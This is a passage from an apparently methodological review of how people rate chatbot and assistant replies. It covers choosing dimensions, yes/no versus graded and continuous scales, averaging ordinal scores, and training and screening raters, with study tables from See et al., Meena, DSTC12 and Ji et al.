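See and colleagues think that the original raters may have been scoring the task, two strangers getting to know each other, which limits how interesting a conversation can be. They also suggest that people use the interestingness scale in very different ways. The follow-up can't separate these explanations, because it asked about the speaker instead of the conversation and also used a forced choice instead of a graded rating. Asking the original raters to score the speaker from 1 to 4 would have shown how much the change from conversation to speaker mattered. ACUTE-Eval, a later method described in the section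 on scoring and choosing, includes tests of different wordings.

### Enjoyable but not human-like

The study's best-known result concerns engagingness and humanness, which researchers had often used as alternative measures of overall quality.

| Partner | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| With less repetition | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| With less repetition and more questions | 3.07 | 2.42 |
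| Human | 3.31 | 3.40 |

In a study by See and colleagues, the most engaging chatbot scored 0.24 points below humans on engagingness but 0.98 below them on humanness. If each average comes from about 100 raters, the first gap is just under two standard errors and the second is more than seven. They conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without being human-like.

The numbers support that, but the two dimensions may still be related, since reducing repetition raised both by more than half a point. The questions also differ in kind, since one is about the rater's own enjoyment and the other is a guess about whether the rater was talking to a person. A rater can enjoy a conversation and still notice one odd sentence that reveals the other speaker is a chatbot. These chatbots are obsolete, but the questions still differ in this way, so measuring only one of them in a study of current chatbots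 isn't a substitute for measuring the other.

### What changed with assistants

Early chatbots often wrote broken English, so fluency was an obvious criterion. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, researchers running human evaluations of dialogue measured fluency and informativeness much less often, probably because newer models do well on both. Researchers who use language models as judges put more weight on helpfulness and on avoiding toxic language. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria by name rather than by the papers' definitions, so some of the trend may be a change of vocabulary.

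People also use assistants to get things done, and the dimensions reflect this. HelpSteer, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2023, contains ratings of responses on five:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall.
- Correctness is whether it includes the relevant facts without errors.
- Coherence is whether it is clear and agrees with itself.
- Complexity is how much expertise someone would need to write it.
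- Verbosity is how much detail it contains relative to the request.

Helpfulness overlaps with correctness almost by definition, because a wrong answer is seldom useful. Complexity and verbosity describe a response, and as with inquisitiveness, the highest score isn't necessarily the best. Which score is best depends on the request. A one-word answer is ideal for someone who wants to know which day to visit the museum, but useless to someone who wants to know its history.

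### Ten dimensions in a 2025 competition

Mendonça and colleagues organised the part of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) in which teams built automatic methods to predict human scores for whole conversations. Students had chatted with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and then filled in surveys. The ten dimensions were empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality.

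The questions for trust, skill, talent and capability were identical except for the word describing how the chatbot seemed, which was "trustworthy", "skilled", "talented" or "capable". Trust is at least distinct from the others, since a skilled chatbot can be dishonest. But it is hard to think of a conversation in which a chatbot would seem talented but not skilled, or skilled but not capable. The definitions include no observable criterion that raters could use to tell them apart.

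Raters also judge different things, because some items are about the partner, some about its responses and one about the conversation. The item for non-repetition is "How repetitive was this chatbot?", which is almost the same as See and colleagues' question. Their labelled options made it clear that the top answer meant no repetition. Without such labels, a high score could mean either that the chatbot was very repetitive or that it rarely repeated itself.

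Teams had trouble working out what the scores meant. Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the competition, wanted to add training data from two older datasets with different dimensions. They had to guess which dimensions matched, and paired recovery from errors with skill, depth of topic with talent, and consistency with trust. They call the matching entirely subjective and say that the instructions given to the human raters would have helped.

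The organisers' baseline, a language model that scored the conversations, didn't use the same definitions as the human raters. The raters' definition of proactivity was moving the conversation along different topics, while the model's instructions defined it as anticipating the user's needs. The model's proactivity scores correlated at −0.02 with the human ones. The different definitions may partly explain this, but the model was small and there were only 120 test conversations, so it is hard to be sure. The model's instructions also described skill and talent in almost the same words.

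Unclear direction could also affect the teams' ranking. Mendonça and colleagues suspected that some participants had reversed certain dimensions, and the official score ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative. A method that ranked conversations backwards therefore scored as high as one that ranked them correctly.

| Entry | Average correlation, ignoring signs | Average correlation, keeping signs |
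|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| The other team | 0.14 | 0.09 |

With the signs kept, the two teams would have swapped places.

### A few broad dimensions or many narrow ones?

A short list of broad dimensions costs less to use and tires raters less. It also reduces false positives. If a researcher compares two equally good chatbots on ten unrelated dimensions, with a 5% risk of a false positive on each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference will look significant. A user choosing an assistant also cares more about whether it is helpful than about its separate scores for skill and talent.

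The main objection to a broad score is that it can hide opposite changes. See and colleagues' more specific chatbot won 84.1% of the choices on interestingness but scored 3.50 for making sense, compared with 3.68 for the version without the adjustment. A developer who saw only an overall score would not know that the chatbot had become more interesting but less sensible, or which quality to work on.

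Narrow dimensions show where a fault lies, and raters can often point to the evidence, such as a repeated sentence. But a longer list adds information only if raters can tell its items apart, and the DSTC12 list suggests that it is easy to write items they can't distinguish. Raters who confuse the dimensions may score them all by general impression, in which case ten scores add little to a single overall score. They may also skip items. Only 54 of the 185 conversations in the DSTC12 development data had scores on all ten dimensions.

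See and colleagues made a sensible compromise. They chose four dimensions that they expected their changes to improve, two for errors that the changes might cause, and two for overall quality. The overall scores showed whether improvements on the specific dimensions mattered to raters.

Researchers can also revise a list of dimensions after a pilot study. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) gives an example from outside chatbots, in which language models checked sentences against nine criteria. The criterion for reputation and recognition overlapped with the one for perceived quality and turned out to combine two kinds of evidence, so the researchers split it and merged one part with perceived quality. Skill, talent and capability would probably also work better merged into one dimension.

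## Choosing the scale: yes/no labels, points and sliders

After choosing the dimensions, researchers have to decide which answers raters can give. A rater judging relevance might answer yes or no, pick a point from 1 to 5, or drag a slider between 0 and 100. The scale needs enough steps to record real differences between replies, but with too many, the scores can largely reflect differences between raters.

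### What a threshold discards

Suppose raters score 100 replies from each of two chatbots on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researcher counts a score of 3 or more as acceptable. The table shows how many replies receive each score.

| Chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Acceptable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70% | 2.8 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70% | 3.7 |

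With yes/no labels, the two chatbots can look the same, even though A is nearly always mediocre and B is usually excellent but sometimes terrible. The result also depends on the threshold. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as acceptable, B wins by 70% to 10%, but if 2 and above count, A wins by 100% to 70%.

A threshold also makes small differences harder to detect. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and half of all replies pass the threshold. To detect a slight difference in average quality, a researcher would need about 157 yes/no labels for every 100 exact scores. If 90% of replies pass, the number rises to about 290. A yes/no question that takes half as long to answer would make up for the loss in the first case but not in the second. A five-point scale also rounds quality off, so its advantage over yes/no labels is a little smaller than these figures.

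Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that the detail lost by using fewer scale points can matter. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses for toxicity and four other dimensions on five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They trained language models on three versions of the toxicity ratings. Training on all five points lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for agree or disagree. However, the agree-or-disagree version left out the neutral ratings, so some of the difference may come from having fewer ratings. Participants also never answered a yes/no question, and they might have answered one more carefully than the collapsed scores suggest.

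### When extra points record only habits

Now suppose that chatbots C and D both give acceptable replies 70% of the time, and that all acceptable replies are equally good and all the others equally bad. Ana, who avoids the ends of a scale, gives C's acceptable replies 4s and the rest 2s. Ben, who likes the ends, gives D's acceptable replies 5s and the rest 1s. C averages 3.4 and D averages 3.8, although yes/no labels would correctly show a tie. If Ana and Ben both rated both chatbots, the averages would be equal, but they would still disagree about every reply's score.

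Yes/no labels solve this problem only because Ana and Ben draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the same place. If Ana were stricter about what is acceptable, her labels would differ from Ben's too.

Ali and colleagues cite survey research in which people tended to avoid the endpoints of a scale. But in *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trained a model to ask good research questions, annotators mostly used the endpoints. They scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and after a quarter of the work, over 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s, so the three middle points were adding very little.

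Sometimes even the people who design a scale can't say how its points differ. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, describes an attempt to define all five levels of each criterion for scoring the models' answers. For some criteria, the levels were so close that even experts struggled to score accurately, so the Salamandra team switched to yes/no labels.

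Merging levels can improve agreement. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a test in which two people judged whether an intervention had corrected each of 25 answers from an Italian language model. Their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.54 on five levels and 0.68 when those levels were merged into two. With only 25 answers, that gap could easily be chance, and kappas for different numbers of levels are not strictly comparable.

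### Labels, middle options and ceilings

Raters need to know what each point means, or one will give a 3 to a response that another would give a 2. Labelling only the ends leaves them to work out what the points in between mean.

The numbers printed beside the labels can also change the answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews survey experiments on this. In a 1991 experiment, the end labels stayed the same, but the numbers ran either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, because they took the low end to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence. On an engagingness scale, 0 might suggest a conversation that failed to interest the rater, and −5 one that was actively unpleasant. A quality that runs from none to a lot is therefore easier to rate without negative numbers.

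A middle option is ambiguous in another way. A rater may choose 3 because the reply is average, because they can't decide, or because the question doesn't apply. If a researcher later converts the scores to yes/no labels, the result depends on how they treat the 3s. Suppose 30 replies score above 3, 40 score exactly 3 and 30 score below. The share of acceptable replies is 70% if the 3s count as acceptable, 30% if they don't and 50% if the researcher drops them.

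A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so undecided raters have to lean one way, and some will do so almost at random. A separate "can't judge" option is often better, because it keeps the midpoint for replies that really are average. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) include this option in their software for language-model judges. The researcher decides in advance whether to skip "can't judge" answers or count them as failures, and could do the same with human raters.

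A ceiling effect occurs when most replies get the top score, so the scores can't show which are better. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found one when raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for freedom from repetition. Most scores were 7 because most summaries didn't repeat anything. For coherence, where scores were well spread out, ranking the summaries gave more reliable results than scoring them, but for repetition it didn't. Adding points to the scale or changing the format won't help when the replies don't have the fault being rated.

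But a ceiling can also occur when the top label is too easy to reach. If "fluent" covers everything from competent to elegant writing, a more demanding top label could separate replies that now all score 5.

### Can researchers average the scores?

A scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal, so 4 is better than 3, but not necessarily by as much as 2 is better than 1. Averaging treats the steps as equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that this can reverse the true order of two systems. It also cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the points as equally spaced and only one gave a reason.

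For example, suppose a score of 1 means dangerous advice, and users would value scores of 1 to 5 at 0, 80, 90, 95 and 100. Chatbot A then averages 87.5 and chatbot B 69.5, although B led by 3.7 to 2.8 on the original scale.

Such a reversal is possible only if the leader changes with the threshold, as it does here. If one chatbot has the larger share of scores at or above each point on the scale, its average will be higher no matter how the points are spaced. Researchers can easily check this before they rely on an average.

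Statisticians have argued about averaging for decades. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) defends the practice by citing Norman (2010), who held that standard methods lead to the right conclusions on such scales. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) disagrees and makes the case for ordinal regression. This method treats each score as a rounded version of an underlying quality, and estimates the cut-points at which raters move from one score to the next. A common form is:

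log-odds of a score of k or lower = cut-point k − quality

The model estimates the distances between the cut-points from the data, so the steps need not be equal. Ali and colleagues used such a model to compare groups of participants. But the common form assumes that one chatbot's advantage is the same at every cut-point, which is not true of A and B. No single number describes their difference well, so a researcher should report the share of replies at each score.

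### Meena's two yes/no questions

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana et al., 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a simple way to evaluate it. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as sensible or not, and specific or not. The score, called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, is the mean of the percentages of replies labelled sensible and specific. Google explains in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) that existing methods were complex and didn't produce consistent agreement among raters.

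Rating replies only for sensibleness would reward dull ones. Adiwardana and colleagues illustrate this with GenericBot, which gives only stock replies. It scores 70% for sensibleness but 0% for specificity, for an average of 35%.

The yes/no format didn't make the judgements easy, however. Raters agreed on 76% of labels for sensibleness and 66% for specificity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

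Crowdworkers judged specificity only for replies they had marked as sensible. All other replies counted as not specific. In the museum example, the reply that recommends Monday because the galleries are quiet is quite specific. But if a rater noticed the contradiction and marked the reply as not sensible, it would also count as not specific.

The rule is reasonable for an overall score, since details are worth little in a reply that makes no sense. But it also makes the two labels dependent by construction:

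recorded specificity = share of replies that are sensible × share of sensible replies that are specific

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's replies are sensible and 60% of those are specific. Its recorded specificity is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If the developers raise sensibleness to 90% and still only 60% of the sensible replies are specific, recorded specificity rises to 54%.

The rule can even create a correlation between unrelated qualities. Suppose that 60% of replies are specific, whether or not they are sensible. If 70% of replies are sensible, the recorded labels would still have a correlation of 0.56. Dividing the recorded rate of specificity by the rate of sensibleness recovers the 60%, but researchers who want to know whether the two qualities are related need to ask both questions about every reply.

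### Scales without steps

On a continuous scale, raters can give any number within a range, either by typing it or by moving a slider. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared two continuous scales with two other formats. They took 50 conversations from Reddit and had three chatbots, all now obsolete, write replies. Four groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers judged the replies for readability and coherence, each in a different way:

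- One group used a graded rating from 1 to 6.
- One group gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, relative to a human-written reply with a fixed value of 100.
- One group did the same, but a formula set the value of the human-written reply.
- One group ranked the three replies from best to worst.

Santhanam and Shaikh measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is high when differences between replies are large compared with differences between raters. A rater who always scores one point higher than the others lowers the agreement version of this measure but not the consistency version.

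| Measure | 1 to 6 | Fixed reference | Calculated reference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable and that the six-point scale is the least reliable, and the agreement figures support this. On consistency, however, the six-point scale tied with ranking for readability and beat ranking and one of the continuous scales for coherence. Its readability figure falls from 0.75 to 0.59 when the calculation includes differences in how high or low workers rated overall, which suggests that workers ordered the replies similarly but used different parts of the scale.

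The continuous scales' higher figures may be due to the reference value that came with both of them, which the six-point scale lacked. The reference value may also have pulled scores towards itself. Readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 and 0.77 in the two groups with a reference value, but at only 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers relied too heavily on the reference value. If so, workers may have agreed more partly because they judged the two dimensions less separately.

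The figures also appear to describe averages over all 40 workers, because most of the figures fall when Santhanam and Shaikh recalculate them for smaller groups. If so, the standard formula for averages implies that one worker's readability scores had a reliability of only about 0.07 on the six-point scale and 0.32 with the fixed reference. Group size also makes it harder to interpret their finding that workers new to rating chatbots were more consistent, since the newcomers were the larger group in all four conditions. The study covered one source of conversations and two dimensions, so it can't show whether the result would hold for a quality such as consistency or engagingness.

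### From 0 to 5, 10 or 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales that differed only in their range of numbers. The items came from six test sets, covering tasks such as summarising, judging toxicity and answering open-ended questions. The table gives intraclass correlations, first among the students and then between the students' average scores and the models'.

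| Scale | Among students | Students and models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models agree best on the 0 to 5 scale. That doesn't make it the most valid scale, because people and models can agree on the wrong scores. The lead over the 0 to 100 scale is also small enough that another 150 items might reverse it.

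Raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether five steps are better than ten. On MT-Bench, the test set most like ordinary requests to an assistant, the 0 to 10 scale did best, with 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5. However, this result is based on only 25 items.

Jo and colleagues tested 16 scale designs on five language models, which scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points, moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. For toxicity, it moved between 29% and 40%. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference. These results come from models, but Jo and colleagues also cite research in which people rated the same things differently on continuous and stepped scales. Converting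 a 7 out of 10 to 3.5 out of 5 may not give the score a rater would have chosen on the shorter scale.

### The same replies on more than one scale

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected yes/no and graded labels for the same chatbot replies. Five annotators compared each reply with one that a professional writer had written for the same point in the conversation. They rated how similar the two were in content, from 1 to 5, and in style, on three levels. They also answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply was reasonable.

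Two pilot studies led to this mixture. Participants found five levels of style confusing. They also struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, because they thought a reply either made sense or didn't.

Content and style scores separated older models from newer ones, but reasonableness labels were almost the same for every model. Subasic and colleagues think this is because language models nearly always write reasonable replies, which would be a ceiling effect. But the scales also measured different things, so an excellent reply can score 1 for content because the writer took the conversation in a different direction.

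The annotators in *MEDAL* gave yes/no labels and also scored each chatbot overall from 1 to 5. Agreement on the labels was above 95% for whether replies were unsafe or factually wrong, but only above 74% for whether they were repetitive. Unsafe replies may have been rare, which raises raw agreement. Repetition is also a matter of degree, so with a yes/no label each annotator has to decide how much is too much.

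Rao and Callison-Burch had a language model judge 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Exact agreement is naturally lower when there are more answers to choose from, but 85% to 93% of the graded judgements were within one step of the reference score. Kappa, calculated with partial credit for near misses on the graded criteria, was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64). Rao and Callison-Burch rightly warn against using these figures to rank types of scale.

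None of these three studies had raters answer the same question about the same reply in both formats, so the effect of the scale itself remains unclear.

### Matching the scale to the decision

Yes/no labels suit decisions about faults that are either present or absent. A company that wants to release a chatbot only if fewer than 1% of its replies give dangerous advice needs a count of such replies, not an average safety score. ABC-Eval, the method introduced in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, uses yes/no labels for specific behaviours such as self-contradiction.

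Graded ratings are better for qualities that vary by degree, such as engagingness, especially when a developer wants to know whether a new version is slightly better. A scale with five labelled points is a sensible default, provided that the same raters score both versions. If several faults could each ruin a reply, a form can combine a yes/no label for each fault with one graded score for the whole reply.

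A slider is worth considering when many people rate each system and the researcher plans to adjust for how each person uses the scale, as in Ji and colleagues' protocol (see the section on training). It adds little if raters can distinguish only three or four levels of a quality.

If a pilot study doesn't show which scale is better, graded ratings are the safer starting point, because a researcher can later convert five-point ratings into yes/no labels but can't do the reverse.

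## Training and screening raters before they score

Two raters who understand a scale can still disagree about whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two annotators scored 120 answers that a language model had already scored for correctness. The annotators and the model mostly agreed on the 1s and 5s, but both annotators gave a 5 to every answer the model had rated 4. Rater training is meant to remove such differences before scoring begins. Screening excludes people who still misunderstand the task or don't pay attention.

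### Six steps and the errors they target

| Step | What the rater does | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Written definitions | Reads what each dimension covers and what to ignore | Misunderstanding |
| Anchor examples | Studies a sample reply for each point on the scale | Differing thresholds |
| Practice items | Scores replies whose reference scores are hidden | Misunderstanding, differing thresholds |
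| Explained feedback | Learns why a score differed from the reference | Misunderstanding, differing thresholds |
| Qualifying test | Scores new replies without help | Remaining misunderstanding, inattention |
| Checks during the work | Scores hidden test items and repeated items | Inattention, fatigue, drift |

Suppose raters practice on the museum chatbot's reply recommending Monday, which has a reference score of 1 for consistency. A rater who gives it a 5 because it sounds confident has misunderstood the dimension, and the feedback should point out the earlier remark that the museum closes on Mondays. A rater who gives it a 2 has noticed the contradiction but judges it less severely. Seeing a reply that deserves a 2 would help this rater more than reading another definition. Raters should not see the reference score until they have answered, because they could otherwise copy it.

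Raters' standards can also drift as they work. After fifty poor replies, a mediocre one may start to look like a 4. Having raters rescore a few early replies near the end can reveal this drift, which a qualifying test on the first day can't detect.

Recent projects combine these steps in different ways. Crowdworkers in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* had to pass a quiz on the definitions and rate every turn before they could rate the whole conversation, which made it harder to skip the reading. The researchers then used hidden test items to find and exclude workers who agreed with experts less than 30% of the time. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluated feedback on fiction, raters completed a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, the researchers checked each rater's agreement with others and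 time per story, and reviewed by hand the work of raters whose numbers were unusual. They replaced about 360 responses from raters who failed these checks.

Studies use other measures to deal with rater fatigue. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), a study of chatbots that remember past conversations, gave its six student raters a set number of tasks a day. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had its three annotators score 209 sessions in different random orders. This keeps the raters from all scoring the same sessions when they are tired, though it doesn't reduce the fatigue itself.

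Strict tests can greatly reduce the number of raters. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), where people marked errors in computer-generated text, 230 people took the qualification task and 50 worked on the main one. The remaining raters may be more careful than the system's eventual users, which is fine for finding errors but less so for measuring enjoyment.

### How much training improves agreement

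Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, compared raters' scores with those of three experts before and after a training workshop. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology used 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply was, to judge language models' replies to people seeking mental-health support. After studying the manual and doing some pilot coding, they scored a set of replies, discussed their disagreements in the workshop and scored a second set. The table shows how often their scores matched the experts'.

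| Reviewer | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues concluded that the workshop was effective because all six remaining reviewers improved, but they had excluded reviewer 7 partly for not improving, so the conclusion is partly circular. The average gain was 4.6 points for the six and 3.8 for all seven. No comparison group scored both sets without the workshop, so practice alone might have helped, or the second set might have been easier. The workshop probably did some good, since most of the reviewers who started furthest from the experts gained the most, but low scores also tend to rise on a second test by chance.

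Writing the manual, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work.

People without specialist knowledge can also learn a detailed standard. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tested language models' advice, two lay raters received descriptions of the scale points, worked examples and a comprehension check. They scored 191 items on three dimensions, and their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79. Their average scores agreed equally well with the two researchers' scores. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers without formal training had a median agreement of only 0.33 with experts and tended to give higher scores. The two studies used different texts and dimensions, so training may explain only part of the gap.

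In both training studies, the same people wrote the definitions and set the reference scores. High agreement with those scores shows that raters learned the designers' standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is good.

### Do examples calibrate raters or bias them?

Shum and colleagues showed raters examples of good and bad replies, which they called calibration. The idea is that raters who have seen the same examples will use the scale in the same way.

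First, the training examples have to cover the range of each scale. If the only example of poor consistency is a chatbot that mentions its daughter and then denies having one, raters won't know how to score a chatbot that merely forgets something. Second, raters have to generalise from the examples as intended. If every example of a 5 for engagingness happens to be long, they may learn to reward length. Third, the examples shouldn't impose the designer's taste. A designer who likes jokes may choose a playful reply as the model 5, and raters who find such replies tiresome may score them highly because they think they're supposed to. This problem is especially hard to notice because it increases agreement between raters.

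*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested a simple kind of example. It followed up on an earlier study by Santhanam and Shaikh, which suggested that a reference value might pull scores towards itself, an effect psychologists call anchoring bias.

The 77 Mechanical Turk workers rated the readability and coherence of replies from three now-obsolete chatbots in 50 conversations, using any number as a score. About half saw a reference reply scored 100 on both dimensions, and the others saw none. Within each half, some workers rated both dimensions on one screen and others rated them on separate screens. The table gives the average scores and the intraclass correlations, which measure how consistently the workers scored.

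| Measure | Screens | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | One | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| Average score | Separate | 61.25 | 69.02 |
| Consistency, readability | One | 0.74 | 0.921 |
| Consistency, coherence | One | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Consistency, readability | Separate | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| Consistency, coherence | Separate | 0.151 | 0.727 |

The reference raised average scores by 14.0 points when both questions were on one screen and by 7.8 when they were separate. It also made scores more consistent in three of the four comparisons. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that the added consistency may come from anchoring, since people who are all drawn towards 100 will give more similar scores whether or not they judge the replies more accurately.

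The results don't show whether the reference harmed the ratings, though. Workers without it had no guide to what 100 meant, so some of the change may be useful calibration. To separate calibration from bias, we would need to know what scores the replies deserved. Santhanam and colleagues also point out that they always showed the number and the reference reply together, so they can't tell which caused the effect.

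Unlike this reference, anchor examples show poor and average replies as well as good ones, so they might pull scores upwards less, but the study can't show that. A researcher could find out by preparing two sets of examples for the same scale and giving each to half the raters. If the two halves score new replies differently, the choice of examples is affecting the results. Having several people with different tastes choose the examples would also help.

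### Using a broken chatbot to detect careless raters

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, relied on screening. Each Mechanical Turk worker talked to six chatbots in random order, sending each at least ten messages. After each conversation, the worker used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements about whether the chatbot was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive, on topic and obviously a chatbot. The sliders were labeled only at the ends, with "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".

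Ji and colleagues had workers rate six chatbots, five of them ordinary systems of the time and one deliberately broken. The broken chatbot ignored what the worker had said, picked a random reply from its training conversations, and replaced some of the words with words from another conversation, producing replies such as "I i am 4 felicia!" If a worker didn't score it significantly lower than the other chatbots, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings.

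| Run | Workers | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker chose the topic | 249 | 173 | 30.5% |
| Exact repeat | 248 | 139 | 44.0% |
| Researchers set the topic | 248 | 171 | 31.0% |

The rejection rate rose from 30.5% to 44.0% when Ji and colleagues repeated their first run without changing anything. Chance alone would not normally produce so large a rise, so worker quality on the same platform can differ considerably between runs. Low pay may be one reason so many workers failed. They received $0.99 for six conversations, or about $1.50 an hour at the first run's reported average of 6.7 minutes per conversation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) paid about $20 an hour, admitted only workers with strong records, and later marked about 6% as low quality. The two studies used different checks, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

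Speed would have been a poor way to find the careless workers. In all three runs, workers who failed took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed, even though they wrote less. In Santhanam and colleagues' study, workers who took longer than average were also generally less consistent, although some of the groups were very small.

Ji and colleagues object to the usual check, in which workers score items with known answers, because someone who gives everything a high score would pass, but this is true only if all the test items deserve high scores. A better argument for testing workers with a broken chatbot is that it works when people rate their own live conversations, for which nobody can prepare correct scores. It also doesn't require workers to agree with one another, so a careful worker with unusual tastes can pass.

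But the check is easy to pass. A worker who notices gibberish may still miss a contradiction about the speaker's job. A worker can also pass by giving the broken chatbot low scores on all seven statements and the others high scores, without considering each statement separately.

### What a repeatable ranking can't show

Ji and colleagues compared ten chatbots: five systems, each with and without a persona. They rejected unreliable workers, standardised each remaining worker's scores, and averaged the scores for each chatbot. The overall averages from the first two runs correlated at 0.969, which they call almost perfect repeatability. They don't report the correlation without screening, so it is unclear how much using a broken chatbot to screen workers contributed to this result.

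The 0.969 correlation also depends on which chatbots they compared. Some were much better than others, which makes it easier to get the same order twice. Among the six best, the correlation between the two runs was about 0.82, and second and third swapped places. Tests of whether one chatbot was significantly better than another gave the same result in both runs for 82% of pairs. The 0.969 figure therefore overstates how certain someone can be when choosing between two good chatbots.

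Even a perfectly repeatable ranking wouldn't prove that each dimension is valid. If all the workers ignored the statements and scored how much they liked each chatbot, the rankings for fluency, consistency and fun would all repeat, because they would all measure liking. The real scores for interest and fun came close to this, correlating at 0.992 across the ten chatbots in the first run, so the repeatability of both is little evidence that workers could tell them apart.

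One of the statements also has a wording problem. It asks whether it was obvious that the worker was talking to a chatbot "as opposed to another human user", but workers had already been told in the instructions that all their partners were chatbots. Some may have answered based on the instructions, and others based on how human the conversation felt. The correlation between runs for this statement was 0.646, the lowest of the seven.

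Researchers need evidence from outside the ratings to check their validity. For example, they could add a contradiction to one of two identical conversations and see whether consistency scores fall more than fluency scores.

### When a different group does the rating

Screening improves one group's work, but another group might still reach different conclusions. Finch and colleagues (preprint 2023, final version 2024) studied four groups of evaluators: 46 students who had talked to the chatbots, eight other students, 32 Surge annotators and three chatbot developers. All received the same instructions and judged conversations from the same set of 400. They rated single conversations from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions and compared conversations in pairs, with ties allowed.

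Identical written instructions weren't enough to make the groups score individual conversations alike. Agreement between groups was low, with Krippendorff's alpha rarely above 0.5 for either format.

Finch and colleagues then measured how large a difference each group saw between the chatbots. For ratings, they expressed the difference between two chatbots' average scores in standard deviations. For choices, they used a similar measure based on how often each chatbot won. The table gives the average size of the difference across all pairs of chatbots.

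| Judgement | Developers | Students who chatted | Other students | Surge annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, rated | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Informativeness, rated | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Consistency, rated | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Overall quality, rated | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality, chosen | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

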